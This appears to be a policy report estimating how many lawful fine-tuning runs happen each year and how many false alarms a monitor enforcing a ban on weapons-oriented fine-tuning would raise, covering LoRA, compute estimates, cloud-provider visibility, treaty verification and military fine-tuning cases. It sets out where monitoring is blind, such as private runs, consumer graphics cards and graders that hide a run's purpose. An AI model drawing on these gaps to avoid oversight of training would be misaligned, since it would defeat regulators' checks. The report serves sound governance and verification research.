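# How much legitimate fine-tuning there is, and how many false alarms monitoring it would raise

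## What a fine-tuning run is and what a monitor would look for

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained AI model. A large language model is a network of numerical weights, or parameters, usually billions of them. Its developer first sets those weights by training the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. This stage, called pre-training, has traditionally taken most of the computation. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, called the base model, and adjusts its weights on a much smaller body of material, for example so that it summarises text in a firm's preferred format or writes better code in an obscure programming language. A fine-tuning run is one execution of this further training, whether or not anybody keeps the result.

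Fine-tuning can also make an ordinary model useful for building, aiming or operating weapons, which this report calls "weapons-oriented adaptation". Some proposed international agreements on AI would prohibit part of this (which part depends on the agreement), and whoever enforced the prohibition would have to find a few prohibited runs among a very large number of lawful ones. Nobody can study them all closely, so a monitor needs a selector, meaning a rule that picks runs for closer review. A selector can use outward signs, such as the size of the run, the identity of the customer or the power draw of the chips. It can also use content inspection, which means examining the training data, the training objective or the behaviour of the resulting model. Content inspection is intrusive and companies have obvious commercial reasons to resist it, so it matters a great deal whether any selector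 can keep false alarms manageable without it.

### Full fine-tuning, adapters and reinforcement

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. The developer supplies example prompts with the answers the model should give. For each batch of examples, the training software measures how far the model's output is from those answers, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that gap (the gradient), and adjusts all the weights slightly to narrow it. This is demanding in memory as much as in arithmetic, because the chips have to hold a gradient and some running statistics for every weight, as well as the weight itself. According to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

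An adapter avoids most of that memory cost. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation: the developer freezes the base model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. Where the base model has a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + γBA

in which γ is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. The narrow dimension that B and A share is the rank. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) works through one matrix from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The matrix holds about 45 million weights, and a rank-4 adapter for it holds 60,416. The saving in total memory is less dramatic but it crosses an important line. In a comparison that the survey reports, full fine-tuning of the whole model took about 60 gigabytes and LoRA about 23, which fits on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

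A monitor has no good reason to exempt adapters, because they usually work as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines compared the two methods on several models, using adapters of ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized datasets for instruction-following and reasoning, the adapters did equally well, provided that they covered all the layers of the network. They fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store.

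Reinforcement fine-tuning differs from both of these in its training signal, which comes from scores instead of a file of correct answers. A developer can do it with an adapter or with the full set of weights. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes a version in which the developer writes a grader, a program that gives each response a numerical score. The platform draws several responses to each prompt, scores them, and shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Very small adapters are enough for this. Thinking Machines found that even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Its explanation was that a single score at the end of a response carries roughly one bit of information, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters. The grader matters for content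 inspection because the purpose of a run can be in the scoring rule while the prompts look innocuous. An inspector who saw only the data file could miss it.

### Open-weight models and hosted services

Who could monitor a fine-tuning run depends on where it takes place. Some developers publish the weights of models, such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, for anyone to download. A person who downloads one of these open-weight models can fine-tune it on their own hardware without opening an account anywhere, and no one else has a record of the run.

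Ordinary businesses make heavy use of this freedom. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters first tried simple LoRA fine-tuning, which improved its models on the target tasks but made them worse at other things. The company now takes a strong open-weight model, continues pre-training it on its own data and then puts it through several further stages of training. Cursor, Cisco and Reddit are among the companies exploring variations on this approach.

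The other route is a hosted service, where a company runs the training on the customer's behalf. OpenAI ran a prominent one but is closing it. It shut out organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, narrowed access again on 2 July, and will accept no new fine-tuning work from existing customers after 6 January 2027. Other companies still host fine-tuning of open-weight models. *Together Post-Training*, from Together AI, for instance, offers supervised and reinforcement methods, with the customer writing the training loop and Together running the infrastructure. But the closure of OpenAI's service removes one place where a model's own developer held the training data for large numbers of runs.

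### Runs, jobs, models and customers

People often mix up four units when they discuss how much fine-tuning there is, and a count in one unit can be badly wrong if it is read as a count in another.

A run is the unit that a prohibition would apply to. A job is an order placed with a hosted service. The customer names a base model, uploads a training file and picks a method, and the service returns a job number. A run on one's own machine involves no job. On a hosted service, one job is usually one run, though OpenAI's platform lets a customer pause a job, test the partly trained model and resume later. A job can also produce several usable models, because the service saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) after each pass through the data.

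Not every fine-tuning run leads to a published model, because someone has to decide to upload the result, and people don't upload failures. Published models made from a base model are called derivatives. Some derivatives don't come directly from a fine-tuning run, because people also make them by merging the weights of existing models or compressing a model to a smaller size.

Customers are far fewer than any of these. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models in the eight months or so since the company opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5. These figures are old and the service is now shutting down, but they suggest a ratio of perhaps a hundred models to each organisation.

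The gap between runs and published results can be just as wide. To find good settings, developers repeat the same training with different ones, which is called a sweep. Thinking Machines swept the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) on 14 models, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. If each sweep tried only five values, that makes 140 runs, and they produced one formula in an article. Other runs maintain existing models. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a scheme for maintaining safety classifiers, models that sort harmful text from harmless. Most alarms in the scheme call only for a correction that takes little compute, but 21 of 100 episodes went on to a fine-tune. A system like that can generate runs for years without producing a published model.

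### How large a run is

The standard estimate of training computation for a dense language model, which the European Commission (2025) adopted in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when a token passes forward through the network, which makes two operations. Passing the error signal back through the layers takes two more, and computing the gradient for the weight itself takes the last two.

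By this formula, fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens (for example, 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each) takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7, or 4.8 × 10^17, operations. An H100, a widely used data-centre chip from Nvidia, has a theoretical peak of 989 trillion operations a second. Real training gets perhaps 40% of that, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run would take about 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes, on one chip. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which is about 20 million times as many as this run uses.

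Training an adapter takes somewhat less computation. The base weights stay frozen, so the software can skip computing gradients for them, and the count falls from six operations per parameter per token to four, plus a small amount for the adapter. The same run would take about 13 minutes. But an adapter may need to see more tokens, so the total saving may be smaller than the one-third saved on each token. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) includes a test of LoRA on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. At rank 8, LoRA reached the same result as full fine-tuning with 0.95 times the total computation and 1.56 times as many training steps. At rank 64, it took 0.85 times the computation and 1.13 times as many steps. Each figure comes from a single run, so the saving can only be estimated roughly.

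Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens is a much bigger job. It takes 4.2 × 10^19 operations, or about 29 chip-hours. The model is too large to train in full on one chip, but eight chips would finish in under four hours. The total is still less than 1/200,000 of 10^25 operations.

The formula gives only a minimum for reinforcement fine-tuning, because the model also has to generate the responses that the grader scores. Runs can be shorter than either example. The classifier fine-tune in *Regime-Conditional Verification* used 480 items and took about six minutes on one A100, an older Nvidia chip.

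### Who could monitor, and what each could see

For many of these runs, the closest party is the cloud provider that rents out the chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) surveyed what providers collect in *Governing Through the Cloud*, partly through interviews with six providers. Providers know the customer's name, payment details and internet addresses. For billing, they record which hardware the customer rented and for how many hours. They also track power consumption and traffic between machines, and some log how hard each chip is working. Their systems are designed so that they normally cannot see customers' code or data. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could probably recognise large-scale pre-training and large-scale inference (the everyday running of a finished model) from such records, but that verifying the code or data behind a workload was "currently not possible" without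 direct access. Their scheme is aimed at frontier models and begins by setting aside the vast majority of workloads as too small to matter, so it would exclude a twenty-minute fine-tune.

Unlike a company that only rents out chips, a hosted fine-tuning service of the kind OpenAI ran receives each customer's training file and, for reinforcement fine-tuning, the grader. It could start inspecting this content immediately if the law required it.

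A national regulator relies on information that others pass on. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a possible audit in which the provider uses its allocation logs and billing records to compute each customer's total operations over a period, multiplying the chips' peak speed, their utilisation, the seconds of use and the number of chips. This total doesn't distinguish one long run from a thousand short ones. The records are also incomplete. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that each provider's records cover only its own machines, nobody combines them across providers, and computers on a company's own premises don't appear in them.

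Some regulators can also demand documents from model developers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request information, evaluate models itself, order a recall and, since 2 August 2026, impose fines. These powers give it considerable access to content, but they apply to "providers" of general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Nearly all fine-tuners fall below that threshold, so these powers don't cover them.

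A treaty body would start with the least access and might have to negotiate for the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how states such as the United States and China could check on each other. The methods it covers include declarations of chips and data centres, inspectors who count the chips and install cameras, registries of what each chip has been doing, re-running a sample of declared workloads in a data centre that both sides trust, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes. Much of this relies on the argument that once inspectors have accounted for enough chip-hours, too few remain for a violation. This is a good argument for giant pre-training runs, which Scher and Thiergart chose to study (they allow that agreements may later need to cover post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning). But it is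 very weak for a violation that needs only twenty minutes on a single chip, because no registry of a large data centre will ever be complete enough to rule that out.

### What counts as a false alarm

Evaluating a selector involves four rates, which a fire alarm can illustrate. The detection rate is the share of prohibited runs that the selector flags, like the share of real fires that set off the alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of lawful runs that the selector flags, like the share of fire-free days on which the alarm goes off. The base rate is the share of all runs that are prohibited, like how common fires are, and doesn't depend on how good the selector is. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are prohibited, like the share of alarms that turn out to be fires.

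London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms* page gives a real example of low precision. Automatic alarms accounted for 47,500 calls in 2025, 34% of all the incidents the brigade attended, and fewer than 1% of the calls from non-residential alarms turned out to be fires. Most alarms are false because there are many alarms and few fires. The alarms may still be excellent at detecting smoke, which this figure doesn't measure. In response, the brigade stopped attending automatic alarms between 7am and 8.30pm unless a person confirms a fire, with exceptions for homes, hospitals, schools and other sensitive sites.

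These rates are easy to confuse in discussions of AI monitoring. Heim and colleagues note that researchers have built classifiers that identify workloads with about 95% accuracy, and warn that even a 5% error rate could be too high once providers start reporting customers to a regulator. That 5% is the share of all workloads that the classifier mislabels. The share of reports that involve innocent customers can be much larger when violations are rare.

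## Counting the fine-tuning runs

The number of false alarms depends heavily on the number of lawful fine-tuning runs, which nobody counts. A run usually leaves a public trace only when someone uploads the resulting model or, occasionally, when a company that sells fine-tuning advertises its volume. Adding up four groups still gives a rough annual total: runs behind publicly shared models, runs on commercial services, runs that organisations do privately, and runs behind academic papers. Some of the inputs are measurements and others are guesses, so each group has a low, a central and a high value.

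### Public models

People share most public models on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. It now has over 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the platform's autumn report. For an annual estimate, the growth matters more than the total. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) gives 2.96 million public model repositories (project folders that usually hold one model each) in the summer, up from 2.43 million about 212 days earlier. That is an increase of 530,000, or 2,500 a day. At that rate, people would add roughly 910,000 repositories a year.

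Very little of this comes from large companies. AMD and Nvidia published more new open models than anyone else in the period, and each published only a little over 200. The rest is a huge number of uploads by individuals and small groups. Most of these are hardly used, as 85.6% of the models on the platform have fewer than 200 total downloads.

Not all of the 910,000 are fine-tunes. Some are models trained from scratch, and many are copies of existing models in a different file format. Tags in a model's Hugging Face record can name its parent model and the relationship between them (fine-tune, adapter, merge or compressed copy). Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to draw family trees from the records of 1.86 million models. A derivative without such a tag looks like an original model. Documentation on the platform is often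 incomplete in general, and Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of the models had no descriptive page.

The tags give the following split for seven of the organisations whose models people most often build on. The counts date from when Qwen, the open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, had about 135,000 derivatives.

| Developer of the base model | Fine-tunes | Adapters | Compressed copies | Other | Total |
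|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 28,908 | 94,320 | 9,564 | 1,761 | 134,553 |
| Google | 32,433 | 38,865 | 3,187 | 218 | 74,703 |
| Black Forest Labs | 812 | 37,779 | 211 | 21 | 38,823 |
| Meta | 21,056 | 13,225 | 3,597 | 940 | 38,818 |
| OpenAI | 12,304 | 3,592 | 672 | 28 | 16,596 |
| Mistral | 4,388 | 5,974 | 2,116 | 1,076 | 13,554 |
| DeepSeek | 3,131 | 2,100 | 1,748 | 460 | 7,439 |

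The mix of adapters and full fine-tunes varies a lot between developers. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and 97% of the derivatives of its models are adapters. For Meta's models, full fine-tunes outnumber adapters. Across the twenty most-used developers, 93% of about 424,000 derivatives are fine-tunes or adapters, and each of those required at least one training run.

That 93% is probably too high. A compressed copy stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine, and making one usually involves no training. The most popular format is GGUF, used to run models on personal computers. The AI Wire reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, about three times the number of compressed copies in the table. Uploaders may label many conversions as something else, or the larger number may include conversions of other people's Qwen fine-tunes. If all 28,531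 belong in Hugging Face's summer total of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, then at most 81% of that total came from training. Individual models can be much further from the average. Laufer and colleagues describe an IBM language model with eighteen direct derivatives, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen compressed copies. The table also has no merges, because the breakdown behind it records none for any developer. People do publish merges, so the breakdown must either omit them or count them in another column.

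### Two counts of Qwen derivatives

Qwen is the largest family and so the most useful for measuring growth, but there are two very different totals for its derivatives. In August 2026 Alibaba said in an emailed statement that Qwen had more than 300,000, as Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026), published the same week, gives a figure of 151,448 in a passage that Constellation Research quotes.

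One possible reason is that Alibaba counts derivatives on more websites. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article republished by a Chinese trade-promotion body, says that Alibaba's download total includes other platforms such as ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face. It gives the 151,448 derivatives as the number "on Hugging Face alone". Alibaba's derivative count may well include those other platforms too, though the article says this only about downloads.

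The counting rule could explain most of the gap, even without counting models on other platforms. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, and more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag, or about 1.8 times as many. Multiplying the summer figure by the same ratio gives about 268,000, which is most of the way to Alibaba's number.

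The two rules can differ this much because many models descend from Qwen indirectly. Unsloth, a community account and the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face, republishes popular models in compressed and ready-to-fine-tune versions, many of them based on Qwen. If someone fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model, the narrow rule can credit the result to Unsloth, while the broad rule, which counts by tags, would credit it to Qwen. The narrow rule is better for adding up families, since the broad one could count the same model twice.

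Under the narrow rule, Qwen gained about 180 to 210 derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, equivalent to 66,000 to 77,000 a year. The total had passed 170,000 by the time of the autumn report, which fits a similar pace. Qwen had 32% of the derivatives of the twenty most-used developers, so if the others are growing in proportion, all twenty gain about 220,000 a year. Excluding copies that involved no training leaves roughly 180,000 to 210,000 a year.

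The low estimate for newly published fine-tunes is therefore 200,000 a year. It leaves out derivatives that have no tag or whose base model is outside the top twenty. The high estimate is 900,000 a year, which counts nearly every new repository as a fine-tune.

The software that repositories declare offers a hint for the central estimate. In seven months, the number of repositories declaring the GGUF library grew by 464%, while the number declaring Transformers, a standard library for training and running language models, grew by only 16%. If the total number of public models had grown by 16% instead of 22%, there would be about 670,000 new ones a year, including some that people trained from scratch. A central estimate of 500,000 seems reasonable, but it could easily be off by a few hundred thousand.

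### Commercial services

Companies that sell fine-tuning know how many jobs they run but rarely publish the number. An exception is the data company Databricks, whose *A Compact Guide to Fine-Tuning and Building Custom LLM's* says that customers of its Mosaic AI service had built over 200,000 custom AI models in the year to June 2024.

The 200,000 figure comes from Databricks' own marketing guide, which doesn't define "custom AI model". Elsewhere in the guide, Databricks uses "custom models" for both fine-tuned models and models pre-trained from scratch. The great majority must be fine-tunes, because pre-training costs far more. In the guide's own example, MPT-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, pre-training cost $250,800 and instruction fine-tuning cost $46. It is less clear whether the 200,000 includes small non-language models, or whether a customer who tried ten settings counts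 as having built ten models or one.

OpenAI's figures from 2024 are ambiguous in the same way, but they average perhaps a hundred models per organisation. Few businesses have a use for that many different fine-tuned models, so most of them were probably trials. For hosted services, then, the number of models is probably close to the number of runs, and multiplying it to allow for failed experiments would count those experiments twice.

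OpenAI's "hundreds of thousands" of models in eight months must mean at least 200,000, or 300,000 a year. Adding Databricks brings the total to 500,000 runs a year around the start of 2024. If the volume has doubled since then, the total would be 1 million runs a year by early 2026, with 600,000 at OpenAI and 400,000 at Databricks. The doubling is a guess, but growth was certainly fast for part of this period, as the number of public models on Hugging Face almost doubled in 2025 alone.

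The number of fine-tuning runs on the services of Baidu, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Together AI and Thinking Machines (whose service is called Tinker) can only be assumed. Three of these companies run the largest clouds in the world, so it would be surprising if they and the others did less fine-tuning than Databricks. A total of 1.4 million runs a year for all six is a plausible rough guess. Runs on Tinker and Together are also hard to define, because customers send a stream of small instructions and there may be no single order that corresponds to a run. The provider would have to decide where one run ends and the next begins before it could report a number.

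### The closure of OpenAI's service

OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning changes both the number of fine-tuning runs and who can observe them. The final cut-off is in January 2027, but customers who fine-tune only occasionally have already lost access. Since July, according to OpenAI, an organisation has been able to start a job only if it has used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. Existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both eight days after the cut-off. A business that relies on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will therefore have to replace it, and won't be able to do so with another fine-tune from OpenAI's self-serve platform.

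Some of these businesses will give up fine-tuning and write better prompts for a newer model. Others will move to a service that hosts open-weight models, or download an open-weight model and train it themselves. There is no evidence yet on the proportions. If OpenAI's 600,000 runs split evenly among these three options, 200,000 would disappear, 200,000 would move to other hosts, and 200,000 would be done by the businesses themselves, without any fine-tuning service receiving the training file.

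The central estimate for the hosted total after the closure would then be 2 million runs a year: 400,000 at Databricks, 200,000 that moved from OpenAI, and 1.4 million at the other six services. The low estimate is 300,000, which assumes that Databricks has not grown since 2024 and that all the other services together add only half as many runs as Databricks. The high estimate is 6 million, three times the central one.

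### Runs behind each published model

Someone who publishes a fine-tuned model has usually trained several versions of it. The best evidence on how many again comes from Databricks. In 2024 it published a comparison of "logged" models, which its customers saved while experimenting, with "registered" models, which they had chosen as candidates for real use. Customers logged 16 models for each one they registered in February 2023, but only 5 by March 2024.

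These ratios cover all kinds of machine learning, much of which consists of small statistical models that train in seconds. People presumably run fewer trials when each one takes an hour on an expensive chip. On the other hand, a run that crashes or is stopped early is still a run, but it may never produce a logged model.

Hugging Face is also less selective than a company's register of approved models. Training software can upload results automatically, and the many repositories with almost no downloads look much more like experiments than finished products. If someone trains eight versions and uploads all eight, the right multiplier is one. For these reasons, the low estimate uses 3 runs per published model and the central estimate uses 5, the more recent of Databricks' two ratios. The high estimate uses 16.

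Operators of AI research clusters have also published job traces, which are logs of everything the cluster's scheduler ran. A job in a trace can be a test of a finished model, a debugging session or a stretch of pre-training, and a single run that crashes and restarts can appear as several jobs. A trace would yield this multiplier only if the operator labelled the jobs by purpose and recorded which results anybody kept.

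With these multipliers, the runs behind published models come to 0.6 million a year on the low estimate, 2.5 million on the central one and 14.4 million on the high one.

### Private runs

The hardest group to count is organisations that fine-tune open-weight models on their own or rented machines and don't publish the results. Hugging Face's statistics don't include them. Download counts can't be used to estimate their number, because most people who download a model only want to run it, and automated systems download the same small models repeatedly.

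An estimate can start from the number of organisations that fine-tune models and the number of runs each one does. Interest in open-weight models has spread well beyond technology companies, and over 30% of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue) now have verified accounts on Hugging Face, though having an account doesn't mean that a company trains models. Suppose that 30,000 organisations worldwide do some private fine-tuning. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, so this would be about one organisation for every 430 users, which doesn't seem too high.

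The only available guide to the number of runs per organisation is OpenAI's average of about a hundred. Organisations that run their own training would exceed that if they differed only in being more serious about it than the average customer of a hosted service, as they probably are, and in paying no fee for each job. However, having to set up and maintain the software would lower their number of runs. At 100 runs each, 30,000 organisations make 3 million runs a year.

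The number of runs per organisation varies widely around the average. A small firm might do three runs in a year. A company that develops its own models might do tens of thousands, and routine maintenance of its safety classifiers could add hundreds more. A few such companies could do more runs than all the small firms combined. The low estimate is therefore 250,000 runs (5,000 organisations averaging 50 each), and the high estimate is 30 million (100,000 organisations averaging 300 each).

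### Academic papers

Researchers fine-tune models to compare the results, so they do many runs and often publish none of the models. Thinking Machines' study of LoRA is an extreme case, since finding its learning rates alone probably took at least 140 runs. But a fairly ordinary paper might compare four methods on three models, repeating each combination with three random seeds (starting points for the random numbers used in training) to see how much the results depend on luck. That makes 36 runs, not counting mistakes and the settings the researchers tried first.

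Open-weight models dominate this work. At the most recent editions of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the three main machine learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models were three times as common as papers that used only closed ones, according to 凤凰网's summary of the autumn report. Many of these papers only test the models, without training them. But the three conferences are a small part of the literature, and the use of open-weight models in other sciences is growing quickly. Between 1 January and 20 November 2026, people published about 14,800 scientific models on Hugging Face, up from about 6,200 in the same period of 2025.

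The central estimate assumes 20,000 papers a year that involve fine-tuning, with 50 runs each, or 1 million runs. The low estimate assumes 10,000 papers with 20 runs each, or 200,000. The high estimate assumes 50,000 papers with 200 runs each, or 10 million. All three paper counts are guesses. Someone could measure the number fairly easily by reading the methods sections of a random sample of recent papers.

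### AI agents that launch runs

Until recently a person had to start each experiment, which limited the number of runs. Someone training a classifier would try a few settings and settle for an adequate result, because each further attempt took time and attention. With AI coding agents, further attempts take much less of both. An agent can write the training script, start the run, read the score, change a setting and start again, and it can continue overnight if the user allows it. At 20 minutes a run, a single chip can complete 72 runs a day.

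According to Hugging Face's data on agent traffic, coding agents already train models on Jobs, the company's service for running code on rented machines. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an agent created about one in seven of the new repositories on the platform. The platform gained about 2 million repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of the year, so if September was an average month, these agents created about 29,000 that month. About 6,500 of those were Spaces, which are small web applications, and the other 22,000 or so were models and datasets, in unknown proportions.

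If agents' share of fine-tuning runs matches their share of newly created repositories, they start one run for every six that people start, which adds 17% to the number of runs people start. Agents probably start more than this, because they can retry with little effort and some of them don't identify themselves. The central estimate therefore adds 25% to the sum of the four groups. The low estimate adds nothing, and the high estimate doubles the sum, which assumes that agents start as many runs as people do. Adding agents' runs separately causes a little double counting, because the number of new public models already includes those that agents uploaded.

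Even a correct figure for 2026 would soon be out of date. The number of Spaces that agents created in a month rose from about 3,000 in April to 6,500 in September. If agent-launched runs grew at that pace for a year, they would increase more than sixfold, which on the central estimate would double the world total. The comparison is loose, because Spaces are not training runs. There is also some evidence against such growth, since the number of new Qwen derivatives per day stayed roughly flat in 2026 while agents were becoming more common. Agents may mostly do work that people would otherwise have done by hand, or there may be extra runs whose results nobody publishes.

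### The ceiling set by the supply of chips

The number of AI chips in the world puts an upper limit on the number of runs, but the limit is so high that it is almost useless. Suppose that the world's AI chips are together equivalent to 20 million H100s. This is a round number, and the argument would survive an error of a factor of ten. In a year they provide

20,000,000 × 8,760 hours ≈ 1.75 × 10^11 chip-hours

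A typical small run takes about a third of a chip-hour, so the chips could complete about 500 billion runs in a year if they did nothing else.

Ten million small runs take 3.3 million chip-hours, which 380 chips can provide if they work all year. A single company could own that many chips and, with a few persistent agents, could in principle do as many runs in a year as the rest of the world together, without using enough computation for anyone else to notice.

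Even if 120 million runs a year each took 29 chip-hours, like the earlier example with 70 billion parameters, they would occupy about 400,000 chips, or 2% of the assumed stock. That stock excludes consumer graphics cards, which can train adapters for smaller models.

Money does not limit the number of runs any more tightly. At the $46 that Databricks gave in 2023 for fine-tuning MPT-7B, 10 million runs would cost $460 million and 120 million would cost about $5.5 billion. These sums are substantial but small for an industry that builds data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

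### The total

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New published fine-tunes a year | 200,000 | 500,000 | 900,000 |
| Runs per published fine-tune | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Runs behind published models | 0.6 million | 2.5 million | 14.4 million |
| Runs on hosted services | 0.3 million | 2 million | 6 million |
| Private runs | 0.25 million | 3 million | 30 million |
| Runs for academic papers | 0.2 million | 1 million | 10 million |
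| Sum of the four groups | 1.35 million | 8.5 million | 60.4 million |
| Multiplier for AI agents | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| **Runs a year** | **1.4 million** | **11 million** | **120 million** |

The groups overlap somewhat. A researcher might train a model on a hosted service, describe it in a paper and upload it to Hugging Face, so the same run would appear in the table three times. This overlap makes the totals somewhat too high, while leaving out models published only on ModelScope and similar sites makes them too low. Both errors are probably small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. The low and high totals span an unrealistically wide range, because they assume that every input is wrong in the same direction.

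The total depends most on the number of private fine-tuning runs. With every other input at its central value, the total is 7 million using the low figure for private runs and 44 million using the high one. The most influential single assumption is the number of organisations that train privately, which also has the least evidence behind it. The total would be 7.5 million with 5,000 such organisations and 19 million with 100,000. A survey asking businesses whether they had fine-tuned a model in the past year, and how many times, would improve the estimate more than any further study of Hugging Face.

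Hosted services account for about 24% of the runs in the central column. The share would have been about 28% before OpenAI began to close its service, assuming its customers split evenly between the three alternatives. The drop is small because most fine-tuning was already done outside hosted services. So even a law that required every hosted service to inspect every training file would leave about three-quarters of all runs uninspected, and anyone who wanted to avoid inspection could fine-tune outside a hosted service.

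The rest of the analysis uses an illustrative case of 10 million runs a year, of which 100 are prohibited. The 10 million total is close to the central estimate, about seven times the low estimate and about a twelfth of the high one. A selector with a fixed false-positive rate raises false flags in proportion to the number of lawful runs, so the high estimate would produce about twelve times as many false flags as the illustrative case.

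## Estimating how many runs would be weapons-oriented

The number of prohibited runs depends first on what the agreement prohibits. A ban on any military use would cover a model that helps army medics, while a ban on help with biological or chemical weapons would leave out even a model that picks targets for a drone.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list limits on military models among the rules that states might want to verify. They suggest such a rule could restrict training data, for example by limiting the use of weapons data. But they concentrate on work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and they acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications. They also consider writing a good rule an unsolved problem.

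### Three possible prohibitions

A ban on any military use is the broadest of the three rules compared here. It would clearly cover EdgeRunner 20B, a military version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Its developer trained it on 1.6 million records made from military documents and websites (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, *EdgeRunner 20B*, 2025). On most of the company's tests, which covered infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge, it did at least as well as GPT-5, a much larger model. The ban would also cover a good deal of office work. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a report on a US congressional investigation, the Chinese military asked in July for a DeepSeek or Qwen model to help write medical records and check their quality. If the supplier fine-tuned a model for that job, the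 ban would prohibit the run.

A ban on targeting and weapons control wouldn't cover the medical records or, probably, EdgeRunner, which answers questions rather than aiming weapons. It would cover a target-recognition model that researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences ran on tactical hardware in simulated maritime operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters story, describes this case and a similar one from the National University of Defence Technology, where researchers shrank an image-processing model so drones could use it for navigation and targeting when communications are cut.

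Ukraine has the most open programme of this kind. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* describes a secure platform where companies train and fine-tune models on visual and thermal images of aerial targets, mainly so that interceptor drones can find and destroy attack drones. A targeting ban would cover this work unless it exempted defence, and such an exemption seems hard to make work because the same detector can guide an attack.

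A ban on help with biological or chemical weapons would permit everything described above. In the known cases closest to violating it, safety researchers fine-tuned biological models on virus data to test whether safeguards hold. Whether the ban prohibits those runs depends on whether it exempts defensive research.

| Known case | Any military use | Targeting and weapons control | Biological or chemical weapons |
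|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeRunner 20B | Prohibited | Probably lawful | Lawful |
| Chinese model for military medical records | Prohibited if fine-tuned | Lawful | Lawful |
| Chinese target recognition at sea | Prohibited | Prohibited | Lawful |
| Ukrainian interceptor drones | Prohibited | Prohibited unless defence is exempt | Lawful |
| Safety researchers' virus fine-tunes | Lawful | Lawful | Depends on a research exemption |

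Some cases are difficult under any of these rules. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used a model from the American company Anthropic to generate training data for a classifier that monitors social media. A rule about purpose would permit the run, since its stated purpose is content moderation, but a rule about who does the work might not.

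### What procurement notices count

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its requests for proposals involving AI, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have collected them. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 from 2023 and 2024. A request shows what the military wanted to buy, but not whether anybody built it. The collection covers language and vision models, autonomous vehicles, virtual reality, robotics and data management. Many of the budgets are small and the deadlines are often three to six months away, which suggests that many of the projects are experiments or prototypes. A single project might involve dozens of fine-tuning runs or none.

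A count of the requests that concern targeting would help, but Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by task or technique, because some notices give too little detail and others involve several tasks. Their collection also leaves out classified requests, which presumably include some of the most relevant ones.

Contract awards are closer to actual work than requests are. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 AI-related contract awards to 1,560 organisations in the same two years. Only 338 of these organisations won more than one, so a large share of the awards went to organisations that appear in the records only once. There are about three requests for every award, perhaps because many requests never led to a contract or because the military doesn't publish all its awards.

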